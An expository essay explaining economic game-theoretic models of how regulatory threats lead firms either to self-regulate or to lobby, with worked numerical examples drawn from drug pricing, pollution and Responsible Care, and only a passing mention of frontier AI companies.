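# When a threat of regulation leads firms to regulate themselves and when it leads them to lobby: the formal models, applied to frontier AI

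## What the models ask and the parts they share

In economics, self-regulation means restraint that firms adopt without being legally required to. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) lists financial exchanges, safety standards, limits on advertising and voluntary cuts in pollution as examples. Firms may regulate themselves for several reasons, including to attract customers who care about such restraint. They may also have a political motive, giving up some profit now so that legislators and campaigners will leave them alone later. Since the early 1990s economists have built formal models of this political motive, mostly about prices or pollution.

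A firm that sees a law coming can restrain itself in advance, fight the law with lobbying and campaign money, or wait. The models are used to work out which choice is most profitable, and in particular whether a growing threat of regulation leads firms to restrain themselves or to fight. The companies that build the most capable AI systems face the same decision, with safety work in place of pollution control.

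### Drug prices and the energy tax, 1993

American drug makers took two of these courses at once. Merck, one of the largest, pledged in 1990 not to raise its prices faster than inflation. Bill Clinton then won the presidency on a promise of health care reform, and in the spring of 1993 leaks suggested that a White House task force would propose price controls on medicines. By one measure, pharmaceutical shares lost over 40 per cent of their market-adjusted value in the year the plan took shape. In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram (2006) ranked the companies by how much price controls would hurt them, based on their sales to the elderly and their drugs' remaining patent life. The more exposed companies were more likely to settle on a common percentage price rise for 1993 and more likely to increase their political contributions.

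The plan Clinton unveiled that September contained no price controls on drugs, and the whole reform failed a year later. Ellison and Wolfram point out that it failed for many reasons. So although the case is good evidence that firms will make concessions to head off a law, it is weak evidence that the concessions work.

The same administration also floated a tax on energy in early 1993. Thomas Lyon recounts in the magazine Regulation (2003) that political resistance was fast and powerful, and that the administration had given up on the tax by June. A useful theory has to explain why one threat led to some restraint and another led mostly to opposition.

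### Who moves, and in what order

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell 2004) gives the simplest version of the shared game and most of its notation. The three players are an industry, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, and a regulator.

The industry moves first, choosing a level of *voluntary effort* (V), meaning costly restraint that a firm adopts before any law requires it. For the drug makers, V was the price increases they gave up.

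The group observes V and decides whether to campaign for a law. A campaign has an *organising cost* (k), which is what citizens or advocacy groups must spend to start one. They have to find out how the issue affects them, work out which remedies might help, and agree on a common strategy, all before they have persuaded a single legislator. (Maxwell and colleagues write this cost as f.)

If the group pays k, the regulator proposes a *mandatory standard* (M), the level of restraint the law would impose if it passed. M measures the *stringency* of the threat. The proposal then becomes law with a *passage probability* of ρ (rho).

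Lyon and Maxwell treat ρ, the probability that the law passes, as fixed. In most real cases firms can lower it by lobbying, and the *blocking cost* (b) is what they must spend to lower it by a given amount. When both sides spend money to move the law their way, the contest between them is an *influence game*. Maxwell and colleagues put such a game at the centre of their three-stage model, but there lobbying changes the height of M, and there is no separate chance that the law fails. Each extra dollar buys less influence than the one before, because policymakers have limited time for any one issue.

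Economists solve games of this kind by backward induction, working from the last move to the first. They work out what would happen if a bill went forward, then whether the group would pay to get that result, and finally what the industry should do at the start. This method rules out bluffs, because the industry won't believe a group's threat to campaign if the group would lose money by carrying it out.

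The other common element is a *convex* cost of effort, which means that each further unit of restraint costs more than the last. Lyon and Maxwell set the cost equal to the square of the level of restraint, so restraint of 0.1 costs 0.01 and restraint of 0.5 costs 0.25.

### A bargain without words

To see how these parts fit together, suppose the standard M is 0.5, the level Lyon and Maxwell's regulator would choose, and the bill has an even chance of passing. Suppose also that a campaign costs the group 0.1 and that the group values each unit of restraint at one.

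Suppose the industry does nothing. A campaign gives the group an even chance of gaining 0.5, or 0.25 on average. After the organising cost, the average gain is still positive, at 0.15, so the group campaigns. The industry then has an even chance of bearing a cost of 0.25, or 0.125 on average.

Suppose instead that the industry first adopts voluntary effort of 0.3. The law could now add only 0.2, again with an even chance, so a campaign is worth 0.1 to the group. It also costs 0.1, so the group gains nothing by campaigning. Although the two sides never negotiate, both end up better off. The industry loses 0.09 instead of an expected 0.125, and the group gets restraint worth 0.3 instead of an expected net 0.15.

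This is *preemption*, in which the industry makes just enough voluntary effort that the group wanting a law no longer finds it worth campaigning for. In Lyon and Maxwell's notation, the group does not campaign when ρ(M − V) is no greater than k, so the smallest sufficient effort is V = M − k/ρ. The industry can offer less than the law would demand because campaigning is costly for the group and might fail. Maxwell and colleagues call the gap a wedge that political costs drive between the value of voluntary and mandatory restraint.

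If k were 0.25 or more, the group would not start a campaign even if firms did nothing. This is a *blockade*, in which organising costs the group too much, or would gain it too little, to be worthwhile. Firms then do best to wait, because money spent on voluntary effort would be wasted.

With these numbers, the industry prefers a certain 0.3 to an even chance of 0.5 because the cost is convex, so each unit of restraint costs more than the one before. If every unit cost the same, the industry would compare 0.3 with an average of 0.25 and risk the bill instead.

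Cheap lobbying can also undo the bargain. If the industry could cut the bill's chances from one half to one fifth by spending 0.02, it would expect to lose 0.07 in all, including the lobbying, even if the group went ahead with its campaign. Restraint would cost it 0.09, so it would lobby instead.

This argument depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that voluntary effort is irreversible. Lyon and Maxwell treat it as a sunk investment. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that a firm might build it into its production technology, or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how it produces. Without such a commitment, the firm could abandon the effort once the campaigners stopped campaigning, and the campaigners would know this. The drug makers don't fit this assumption well, because a company that holds its prices down one year can raise them the next.

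The second assumption, which Maxwell and colleagues make explicitly, is that a given level of restraint costs the same whether a firm chooses it or a law imposes it. Lyon's article in Regulation suggests that voluntary restraint may cost less, because firms can pick their own technology, while the political process often produces inflexible rules. If so, the formal model leaves out a reason for firms to preempt regulation.

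### Many firms, or a regulator at the table

The discussion so far treats the industry as a single actor, but real industries consist of rivals. A law that never comes benefits all of them, including those that did nothing to prevent it. Each firm therefore has a reason to *free-ride*, that is, to leave its rivals to do the work of preventing the law. The drug makers' trade association tried to address this problem by asking the US Department of Justice for an antitrust exemption, so that it could enforce an agreement to hold price rises to the rate of inflation. The department eventually refused. Ellison and Wolfram found a common price rise anyway, which they interpret as the industry's answer to its collective-action problem.

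Citizens free-ride too, and probably more, because there are so many of them. That is one reason why k is often high.

A *voluntary agreement* is a target that a regulator and firms negotiate in place of a law. Merck's pledge was instead voluntary effort, which firms choose alone. If the White House had dropped price controls in return for a ceiling negotiated with the manufacturers, that would have been a voluntary agreement. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements of this sort, in which the threat of legislation leads polluters to negotiate. The distinction matters because a regulator who negotiates has bargaining power and aims of its own, whereas an advocacy group in the simple game can only campaign or stay out.

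### Debts to older theories

The idea that groups obtain regulation by supplying politicians with votes and money goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Voters are at a disadvantage because learning about any one policy takes effort and a single vote changes little, so most people sensibly remain ignorant of most bills. Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign because they have less trouble with free-riding. Maxwell and colleagues credit Stigler, and Sam Peltzman's 1976 extension of the theory, for their assumption that it costs money both to organise and to lobby. They set the firms' own organising cost to zero, reasoning that firms are few and can easily tell what a rule would cost them.

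Stigler's main thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He regarded burdensome regulation as the exception. Preemption models are about that exception rather than the main thesis, since a firm has no reason to head off a law it wants.

The influence game comes from Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). Policy in that theory is the equilibrium of a contest between groups, and the result depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much effect extra pressure has, and how many members each group has. Maxwell and colleagues kept the contest and added an earlier move in which firms can change its starting position.

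That earlier move has a precedent in work on monopoly. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, studied a monopolist that fears price regulation. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates the mechanism and extends it to a firm whose costs the legislators do not know. Any legislator can propose a bill, and one bill is enough, but proposing it takes time and effort. Each legislator would rather a colleague did it, so each proposes only with some probability. That probability rises with the gain from regulation, so a lower price makes a bill less likely by reducing the gain.

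Suppose there are two legislators and a bill costs its sponsor 1. If regulation would bring a gain of 4, Saglam's formula gives about a 94 per cent chance of a bill. If the firm lowers its price until the gain is only 2, the chance falls to 75 per cent. The firm therefore charges less than an unthreatened monopolist would, lowering its price to the point where the lost profit balances the benefit of a smaller chance of regulation.

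In Glazer and McMillan's model, each bit of restraint by the monopolist lowers the risk of regulation a little. In Lyon and Maxwell's preemption game, when the industry knows k, effort below the preemptive level gains the industry nothing, because the group campaigns anyway. Models like Glazer and McMillan's tend to produce a little restraint in many circumstances, while models like Lyon and Maxwell's tend to produce a lot or none.

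### What "a strong threat" can mean

Many scholars believe that voluntary approaches work best under a strong regulatory threat, and Segerson (2018) names several of them in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*. But "strong" can refer to at least four different quantities.

| Quantity | The threat is stronger when it is | For the drug makers in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Stringency (the height of M) | higher | how far price controls would have cut into planned prices |
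| Passage probability (ρ) | higher | the chance that Congress would pass controls once somebody proposed them |
| Organising cost (k) | lower | what supporters of controls had to spend to start a campaign |
| Blocking cost (b) | higher | what the companies had to spend on lobbying to reduce that chance |

These quantities often move together, which makes them hard to tell apart in data. Maxwell and colleagues, for instance, measure the threat of regulation in each American state by the number of conservation group members per head. They acknowledge that a large membership indicates both that people care about the environment and that an organisation already exists to campaign for it. Greater concern raises what a campaign is worth to citizens, while an existing organisation lowers k.

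In the models these quantities can vary separately, and firms respond differently to each. Raising stringency alone can either increase self-regulation or end it. With the earlier numbers, raising M from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the effort needed for preemption from 0.3 to 0.4, which the industry still finds worthwhile. If M rises to 0.7, preemption would take an effort of 0.5 and cost 0.25, while risking the bill costs 0.245 on average, so the industry abandons restraint altogether.

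Economists also disagree about the other three. Maxwell and colleagues find that a lower k leads firms to make more effort, up to the point where preemption costs more than fighting regulation. Lyon and Maxwell find that a higher ρ can raise or lower effort. Economists disagree most about b. Some conclude that voluntary agreements are possible because firms have the power to block a law, while others conclude that firms lobby instead of restraining themselves when lobbying is cheap.

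## The Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett model: effort until preemption costs more than a fight

Maxwell and colleagues replace the fixed standard of the simple game with a lobbying contest, in which each side's spending depends on how much restraint the firms have already adopted. This makes the model harder to solve, but unlike the simple game, it can be used to examine whether voluntary effort weakens the campaign for a law.

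In the model, an industry's pollution harms its own customers, who have to organise themselves because there is no separate advocacy group. Firms first choose V. Consumers then decide whether to pay the organising cost k and enter the influence game. Finally, firms produce and sell under the resulting standard.

### Solving the three stages

Backward induction starts with the market. By then everyone knows the total restraint, Z, which is V plus whatever the law has added. The firms play a Cournot game, a standard model in which rivals selling the same product each choose a quantity and the total quantity determines the price. Restraint raises both the cost of making each unit, c(Z), and the fixed cost of equipment, h(Z). Each firm chooses its output q to maximise

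[P(Q) − c(Z)] × q − h(Z)

where Q is the output of the whole industry and P(Q) is the price at which it sells. Since the firms are identical, each ends up with the same profit π(Z), which depends only on total restraint. Profit falls as Z rises, and it falls faster the higher Z already is.

(The article's formula for that fall counts only the higher cost of a firm's own output. In a Cournot market the rivals face the same higher cost and also cut production, which raises the price and gives part of the money back. With two firms and a straight-line demand curve, they recover a third of what the higher unit cost would otherwise take. The rest of the argument needs only that profit keeps falling at an increasing rate.)

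In the influence game, each firm chooses its lobbying l to maximise π(Z) − l, and each consumer chooses an amount s to maximise U(Z) − s. The utility function U(Z) combines two effects of restraint, which makes the product dearer and the environment cleaner. At low levels of Z the cleaner environment matters more, so consumers who enter the contest push for more restraint. Two first-order conditions describe the best choices:

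Firms: π′(Z) × ∂Z/∂l = 1

Consumers: U′(Z) × ∂Z/∂s = 1

In the first condition, π′(Z) is the change in profit from one more unit of restraint, and ∂Z/∂l is the change in restraint from one more dollar of the firm's lobbying. Both are negative, so their product is positive. A firm keeps lobbying until its last dollar saves one dollar of profit, and a consumer keeps spending until the last dollar buys one dollar of benefit. If either side spends more, the other side's best reply is to spend more too.

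Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one firm and one group of consumers. Restraint of Z is worth 3Z − Z²/2 to the group and costs the firm Z²/2. If the group spends s and the firm spends l on lobbying, the law adds restraint of √(2s) − √(2l), so spending has diminishing returns for both sides. If the firm has made no voluntary effort, the two conditions hold when the group spends 2 and the firm spends 0.5. The law then requires restraint of 1. The firm loses 0.5 from the law and 0.5 from lobbying, for a total of 1. The group gains 2.5 from the restraint, which leaves it 0.5 after campaign spending but before the organising cost.

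### Soft consumers and tough firms

Now suppose the firm has already adopted restraint of 0.3 when the contest starts. The group gains less from further restraint, because the first units of cleaning up are worth the most to it, so it cuts its spending from 2 to about 1.8. The firm has more reason to resist further restraint, because it has already made the cheap cuts and the next ones cost more, so it raises its spending from 0.5 to about 0.6. Maxwell and colleagues borrow terms from Jean Tirole's textbook on industrial organisation and say voluntary effort makes consumers "soft" and firms "tough".

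The law now adds only 0.8 instead of 1, but total restraint still rises from 1 to 1.1 because each unit of voluntary effort displaces less than one unit of mandatory restraint. If a fight is coming anyway, the firm would have done better to make no voluntary effort. With the effort, it faces more restraint and spends more on lobbying, so its total loss rises from 1 to 1.21.

The group's net gain from campaigning, on the other hand, rises from 0.5 to 0.89. But its gain from staying out rises more, from zero to 0.855, because it gets the 0.3 without campaigning. The advantage of campaigning over staying out therefore shrinks from 0.5 to 0.035, and even a small organising cost is now enough to keep the group out.

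Maxwell and colleagues contrast this with ordinary models of entry deterrence, in which an established company tries to keep a competitor out of its market. The competitor earns a fixed amount if it stays out, so the company can deter it only by making entry less attractive. Consumers who stay out of politics still live with the industry's pollution, so the industry can deter them from getting involved by voluntarily cutting that pollution.

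### The least effort that works and the most that firms will bear

Two equations determine what firms do in the first stage. The least effort that keeps consumers out makes them indifferent between accepting V and fighting for more:

U(V) = U(Z(V)) − s(V) − k

Z(V) is the total restraint a fight would produce if the firms had already adopted V, and s(V) is what each consumer would spend on the fight. The solution is the preemptive effort, which again falls as k rises.

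The most effort that firms will bear makes them indifferent between preempting and having the fight with no effort behind them:

π(V) = π(Z(0)) − l(0)

The right-hand side sets effort to zero because firms that expect a fight gain nothing by making an effort first. In the example, the firm would lose 1 in a fight, so it will make an effort of up to about 1.41, which also costs it 1.

Proposition 1 combines the two limits for firms that can coordinate their effort. If k is high enough, there is a blockade. Just below that level, a very small effort keeps consumers out and saves firms the whole cost of a law and of the lobbying before it, so preemption must be profitable. As k falls further, firms have to make more effort. If the required effort ever exceeds the most that firms will bear, they make no effort and fight instead.

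In the example, the blockade holds when k is 0.5 or more. The firm adopts restraint of about 0.16 when k is 0.25, and about 0.32 when k is zero and organising is free. Even 0.32 is far below the 1.41 the firm would be willing to bear, so preemption never becomes too costly.

### Does effort collapse when organising is cheap?

Maxwell and colleagues show that effort can collapse to zero when opponents organise too easily, but they don't claim that it always does, and it doesn't in the example just given. They draw two diagrams. In one, effort keeps rising as k falls to zero, and in the other it drops sharply to nothing at some positive k. They call the choice between them "ambiguous in general" and add in a note that numerical examples of both are easy to produce. In their abstract, which is the same in the 1998 manuscript and the version published in 2000, they say only that a greater threat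 leads firms to release fewer toxic chemicals.

The pattern depends on how much consumers would have to spend on lobbying once they had organised. This spending is a second political cost, separate from k, and if it is large enough it can keep consumers out by itself. It depends on the curvature of the profit and utility functions, meaning how quickly each further unit of restraint becomes more costly to firms and less valuable to consumers. If profit falls steeply, firms will fight hard against a law, and consumers will have to spend heavily to match them. Consumers also spend heavily if restraint is worth a lot to them and its value declines slowly. In either case, consumers will settle for less restraint to avoid an expensive contest.

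Changing one number in the example is enough to produce the collapse. Suppose restraint costs the firm Z²/10 instead of Z²/2. A fight now gives the group restraint of 1.36 for spending of 1.34, so the campaign uses up 42 per cent of the benefit, down from 80 per cent in the original version. The firm loses only about 0.22 in total from a fight, so it will bear at most 1.49 of effort to avoid one.

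| Organising cost (k) | Effort if restraint costs the firm Z²/2 | Effort if restraint costs the firm Z²/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (blockade) | 0 (blockade) |
| 1 | 0 (blockade) | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 (blockade) | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 (fight; the law requires 1.36) |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 (fight; the law requires 1.36) |

When k is 0.2, the group in the last column would accept no effort below 1.52. That effort would cost the firm 0.232, more than the 0.223 a fight would cost, so the firm fights.

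The collapse thus appears in the version where restraint costs the firm little. Costly restraint gives the firm a reason to fight hard, and a group that expects a hard fight will settle for little. The firm's ability to lobby matters for the same reason. If its lobbying had no effect, preemption would fail in both versions whenever k was below about 0.56. These two sets of numbers don't show how common either pattern is, but they do show that a low organising cost alone is not enough to predict a collapse.

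### When rivals have to act separately

The analysis so far has assumed that firms choose their effort jointly, but in Proposition 2 rivals choose it separately. They can still preempt regulation, but over a narrower range, because preemption now requires a higher k.

Suppose that a law and the lobbying before it would cost each of ten firms $10 million if none had made any preemptive effort. Acting together, the firms would accept effort costing up to $10 million each. But if nine make the effort and the tenth does not, consumers still campaign for a law, though less hard, and the law they get adds less restraint. The law and lobbying might then cost the tenth firm only $8 million. That firm will join its rivals only if the effort costs it $8 million or less, and every other firm is in the same position. Effort costing $9 million per firm would therefore benefit all ten, but they can't sustain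 it without an agreement.

Preemption is possible among rivals only because each firm can be pivotal. If the required effort is small, a firm that drops out triggers the law and loses more from it than it saves by dropping out. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, found something similar for agreements that a regulator proposes to an industry. When the benefits of cutting emissions are a pure public good, which every firm enjoys whether it contributes or not, no agreement forms unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. The target plausibly creates a threshold, as consumers' organising cost does in Proposition 2, so that a single firm's absence can be pivotal.

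In Maxwell and colleagues' model, preemption does not necessarily get harder as the number of firms grows. More firms mean more free-riding, but the number of firms also changes what each side would spend in a fight, which can raise or lower the effort consumers would demand. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Seema Arora and Tim Cason, which found that voluntary cuts in pollution were more likely in industries with many competitors than in concentrated ones.

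Proposition 2 shows that rivals can preempt regulation without coordinating, but not that they will. Maxwell and colleagues look only at outcomes in which every firm makes the same effort, and they note that there are many others in which some firms do more than their share. The model doesn't determine which outcome firms should expect, and a trade association may be useful simply because it settles which one they expect.

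### Too little restraint, but a gain for both sides

Maxwell and colleagues then ask whether all this is good for society, and they use two different yardsticks.

Proposition 3 compares the influence game with the choice of an ideal planner who gives equal weight to every firm's profit and every consumer's utility. If there are more consumers than firms, and a fight would lead to some regulation, the fight produces less restraint than the planner would choose. One reason is that spending on influence has diminishing returns. Consumers must outspend the firms to win any regulation, so their last dollar buys less influence than the firms' last dollar. The other reason is that free-riding holds back consumers' spending more than firms'.

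When restraint is costly in the example, the planner would choose 1.5 and the fight produces 1. When restraint is cheap, the planner would choose 2.5 and the fight produces 1.36. These figures reflect only diminishing returns, because the example has one player on each side.

The proposition requires a dollar to be about equally effective in either side's hands, a condition the paper does not emphasize. If each dollar the group spent counted as ten, the fight in the costly version would produce restraint of 2.5, well above the planner's 1.5. The influence game could therefore produce too much regulation instead of too little where campaigners have strong public support and companies do not.

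Self-regulation may move restraint further from the planner's choice. Firms preempt with almost no effort when k is just below the blockade level, but when k is low they may offer more than a law would have required, because preemption also saves them the cost of lobbying. The last column of the table shows both cases, with effort of 0.62 when k is 1 and 1.44 when k is 0.25, compared with the 1.36 that a fight would produce.

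The second yardstick is more forgiving. Proposition 4 compares preemption with the fight that would have taken place if firms had made no effort, and it counts what both sides would have spent. On this comparison both consumers and firms gain. The firms' gain is obvious, since they preempt only if it pays. For consumers the proof takes two steps:

- Once consumers are in a fight, they are better off if firms have already made some effort. The final standard is higher and they spend less to get it.
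- Firms that preempt choose the V at which consumers are indifferent between staying out and fighting. Staying out is therefore as good for consumers as a fight that starts from V, and such a fight is better for them than one that starts from zero.

The first step assumes that neither side's spending has much influence on how effective the other side's spending is. Suppose instead that each extra dollar of corporate lobbying made consumers' spending much less effective. Voluntary effort makes firms lobby harder, and the extra lobbying might then weaken the consumers' campaign so much that the final standard fell. Consumers could accept preemption and still be worse off than if firms had never made any effort. Maxwell and colleagues follow Becker in saying that theory gives no reason to expect the influence to be positive or negative, and they assume only that it is small.

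In the example with cheap restraint and a k of 1, preemption gives the group a benefit of 1.66, while a fight would leave it with 0.82 after expenses. The firm loses about 0.04 instead of 0.22. Both sides gain, although restraint is less than half of what the law would have required. Nearly all of the gain comes from money not spent on politics. Someone who cares mainly about pollution, or any other harm that restraint is supposed to prevent, has no reason to welcome this result. Neither does a bystander who would have benefited from the stricter law without paying for the campaign, because the law would have been worth 3.16 to them and preemption is worth only 1.66.

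In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), Lyon gives a simpler argument for why preemption is unlikely to harm the public. If the industry does too little, activists can still press for a law, using the resources they saved by not fighting for one earlier. They may win a stricter law by building on what the industry has already done. The argument is sensible, but it depends on legislation still being possible when the activists return.

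Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, pose a more direct challenge. Their regulator doesn't wait for consumers to organise, which removes the blockade. It can work to make legislators more likely to pass a law, and it works harder the more a law would add. Early self-regulation leaves less for a law to add, so it makes a law less likely. They find that self-regulation still raises welfare if legislation is the regulator's only instrument, but lowers it if the regulator can first negotiate a voluntary agreement, because the regulator then bargains with a weaker threat of legislation.

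To illustrate their mechanism with numbers, suppose restraint of q is worth 2q − q² to society and costs the firm q², so that the best level of restraint is 1. Suppose also that it costs the regulator ρ² to give a law a chance ρ of passing. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator puts in enough effort to give the law a 50 per cent chance, and the firm would concede restraint of up to 0.71 in negotiation to avoid that risk. If the firm first adopts restraint of 0.2, the regulator puts in only enough effort for a 32 per cent chance, and the firm will concede no more than 0.59. A regulator that can push the firm to its limit therefore gets less restraint if the firm acts early.

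### Coordination and subsidies

One of Maxwell and colleagues' two policy conclusions is that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on restraint. They understand American law to ban collusion to raise prices or limit sales, but not agreements to cut pollution. Coordination lets firms preempt regulation at values of k where they would fail separately, and by Proposition 4 everyone gains from it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example. According to Regulation, the industry created it after the Bhopal disaster because it feared an onslaught of public attacks, and companies had to comply to belong to the trade association.

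The benefit of coordination is limited, because firms still offer only the least effort that keeps consumers out. An antitrust exemption makes a difference only when k is too low for separate rivals to preempt but high enough for a united industry to do so. In that range the alternative is a fight and a law, so the exemption replaces the law with a pact that may be weaker. Maxwell and colleagues report a complaint that at least one member, Union Carbide, had already used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Their model also leaves out agreements that use restraint as a cover for limiting output, which antitrust authorities would worry about most.

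They also conclude that governments should be careful about paying for consumers' political involvement. Some American states fund offices that intervene on behalf of customers when utilities ask to change their rates. In the model, such a subsidy lowers k. The subsidy helps if it ends a blockade, since firms that had done nothing now have to make an effort. In the last column of the table, lowering k from 2 to 1 raises effort from zero to 0.62.

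But too large a subsidy can leave the group worse off. In the same column, lowering k from 0.25 to 0.2 ends preemption and starts a fight, and the group's benefit after its expenses falls from 3.29 to 1.62. Even if the government paid the whole organising cost, the benefit would fall to 1.82. Maxwell and colleagues explain this by treating the organising cost as a kind of commitment. While it is high, firms can rely on consumers to accept a moderate effort without organising. Consumers can't credibly promise this once the cost is low, so firms stop trying to satisfy them.

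The warning depends on how strong the case for a collapse is. With costly restraint, the middle column of the table, effort and the group's benefit both keep rising as k falls to zero, so a subsidy can't hurt consumers. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett leave open which pattern holds, so their argument gives governments a reason to check how firms would respond before subsidising advocates, but not a general reason to refuse. In the last column, the harm consists mostly of lobbying expenses, and restraint falls only from 1.44 to 1.36 when the fight begins.

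### Binding effort, identical firms, informed consumers

Maxwell and colleagues accept that voluntary effort has no strategic effect unless it is binding. They suggest that a firm could bind itself through technology, contracts with environmental groups, or advertising that irrevocably ties its image to its restraint. Advertising seems the weakest of these, since a company can change it.

The lack of a binding commitment matters less if consumers can campaign for regulation again later. If they can do so next year at the same cost, a firm that abandons its voluntary effort will face the same threat again, so it has a reason to keep its word. If their chance depends on a recent disaster or a newly elected government, the firm can wait until that chance has passed and then abandon its effort. Consumers who foresee this will not accept the effort in the first place. The model has only one round,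 so it doesn't cover the difference between these cases.

Effort can also bind firms when they invest in equipment with a built-in limit on how clean it can be, a case the authors consider in their closing remarks. A law that went beyond the limit would force these firms to replace the equipment. Because that would be very costly, the authors expect preemption to be more likely. Firms could presumably choose such equipment for that reason.

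Assuming that firms are identical removes most of the politics within an industry. No firm in the model lobbies for a stricter law to burden its rivals, because every law burdens all firms equally and no newcomers can enter. Consumers can see how much pollution there is but not who produced it, so no firm wins customers by being cleaner. Lyon and Maxwell dropped the assumption in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), where firms differ in what it costs them to cut pollution. Lyon's article in *Regulation* goes further by distinguishing effort by a whole industry from effort by a single firm, which may be seeking an advantage over its competitors. The gains in Proposition 4 apply only to industry-wide effort.

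The model also assumes that consumers are identical. Maxwell and colleagues defend this by arguing that in any real dispute the people who care most about the environment will lead one side, while those who care mostly about prices will in effect side with the firms. Such disputes probably do go this way, but that creates a problem for Proposition 4. The consumers whom firms have to satisfy are then the committed campaigners, so the model's guarantee covers only them. Other people may want more or less restraint than the campaigners were willing to settle for.

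The last assumption is that consumers can compare firms' voluntary restraint with the law they could get, minus the cost of campaigning for it. But gathering the information for this comparison is part of the organising cost, so consumers would need the information to decide whether to gather it. Those who haven't gathered it may well misjudge what a law would do for them, and firms would then need to offer only enough restraint to satisfy people with those mistaken beliefs.

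Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that firms can use modest private rules to head off stricter public ones, and they tested the idea in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a modest effort preempts regulation only if consumers, who calculate correctly, would gain nothing by fighting. If it also deters people who would have gained from a fight, firms can preempt regulation with less effort than the model's minimum. The proof of Proposition 4 then no longer applies, because those consumers are worse off staying out than they would have been fighting.

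## Whether a stronger and more credible threat always brings more effort

Maxwell and colleagues leave out the chance that a bill fails, which matters a great deal to a firm deciding whether to act early. Lyon and Maxwell set out to show that firms do not always do more voluntarily as a law becomes more likely. According to them, most economists and policymakers believed that firms need a strong threat before they will do much, which implies that a more likely law brings more effort.

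### An agreement under the threat of a law

There is a sound argument for the usual view that a stronger threat brings more effort. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator who offers a firm a voluntary agreement. If the two sides can't settle, a law passes with probability ρ. The firm will accept any agreement that costs less than the expected cost of the law. A higher ρ raises that expected cost, and so raises the most the firm will accept.

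The regulator has a limit too, since it won't sign an agreement that is worse for society than taking a chance on the law. Fleckinger and Glachant write out both limits for a model of this kind. With the cost function from Lyon and Maxwell's simple game, and a regulator who values restraint of V at V − V², the limits are:

Firm: V² ≤ ρM²

Regulator: V − V² ≥ ρ(M − M²)

The table shows what they allow when the law would require restraint of 0.5 and legislating costs the regulator nothing. In the middle column, the two sides have equal bargaining power and settle on the level that maximises the product of their gains, the standard formula for such cases.

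| Passage probability (ρ) | Least the regulator will accept | Agreement with equal bargaining power | Most the firm will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Every column rises with ρ. A deal is also always possible, as Segerson and Miceli found for a single firm. Both sides prefer a guaranteed, moderate level of restraint to a gamble between none and 0.5. The firm prefers it because its costs are convex, and the regulator prefers it because the first units of restraint do the most good. If legislating is expensive, the regulator has another reason to settle.

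Bargaining power determines where in the range the agreement falls, and it can matter more than the threat. A regulator who can push the firm to the most it will accept gets 0.22 when the law has a one in five chance of passing, while a regulator with no bargaining power gets 0.15 even when the chance is one in two.

Millock and Salanié (2000), in *Collective Environmental Agreements*, list the cost of public funds as a third factor in Segerson and Miceli's model. A regulator with a weak threat can offer to pay part of the firm's costs, but it has to raise the money through taxes, which are costly to the economy.

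An agreement may also be cheaper to comply with than a law, because it gives firms more choice in how to meet the target. If it made every level of restraint a fifth cheaper, the firm in the table would accept the law's full standard of 0.5 once ρ reached 0.8, and more than that if ρ were higher. Segerson and Miceli conclude that if a law is likely enough, the socially best level of restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

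This reasoning also appears in policy advice. Lyon and Maxwell quote a 2002 survey by Anna Alberini and Kathleen Segerson, which concludes that voluntary approaches can meet environmental goals effectively and efficiently when they rest on "a strong and credible regulatory threat" and reliable monitoring. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2003, found that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches was often questionable and their economic efficiency generally low. But it also argued that many of them would work better if governments really threatened to use other instruments when firms missed their targets.

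### One threat, several firms

The argument is more complicated when one threat applies to a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study firms that will all face a pollution tax unless the industry meets a target. They find that some firms meet the target while the rest free-ride. The industry as a whole still prefers this to the tax, although it is not the cheapest way to reach the target.

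A simplified example shows how a heavier threat can reduce participation. Suppose ten firms must together cut pollution by 12 units or each pay a tax of 4, and each firm's cost is the square of its own cut. Six firms are just willing to meet the target alone, by cutting 2 units each at a cost of 4. If a seventh joined, it could leave again and the six would still meet the target. If one of the six left, the other five would give up and the tax would be imposed.

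Now suppose the tax would cost each firm 9. Four firms cutting 3 units each are enough to meet the target. The threat has more than doubled, but total restraint is still 12 units, and it costs the industry 36 instead of 24.

Millock and Salanié call a result of this kind peculiar and think it contradicts observed practice. The result depends on firms noticing a defector in time to make up its share. In their own model, firms notice too late, so a single defection makes the agreement fail and triggers the tax. A heavier tax then makes each firm more willing to do its part, which is consistent with the usual view.

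Their model also supports the idea that threats should be credible. Uncertainty about future policy makes a collective agreement harder to sustain, even if the expected tax stays the same, because an uncertain tax is less of a threat to firms than a certain one. Suppose a firm that emits e units of pollution earns e − e²/2 before tax. Without a tax it would earn 0.5, and a certain tax of 0.5 per unit would reduce its profit by 0.375. If the tax is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the average loss is only 0.33, because the firm pollutes little when the rate is high and so pays the high rate on few units.

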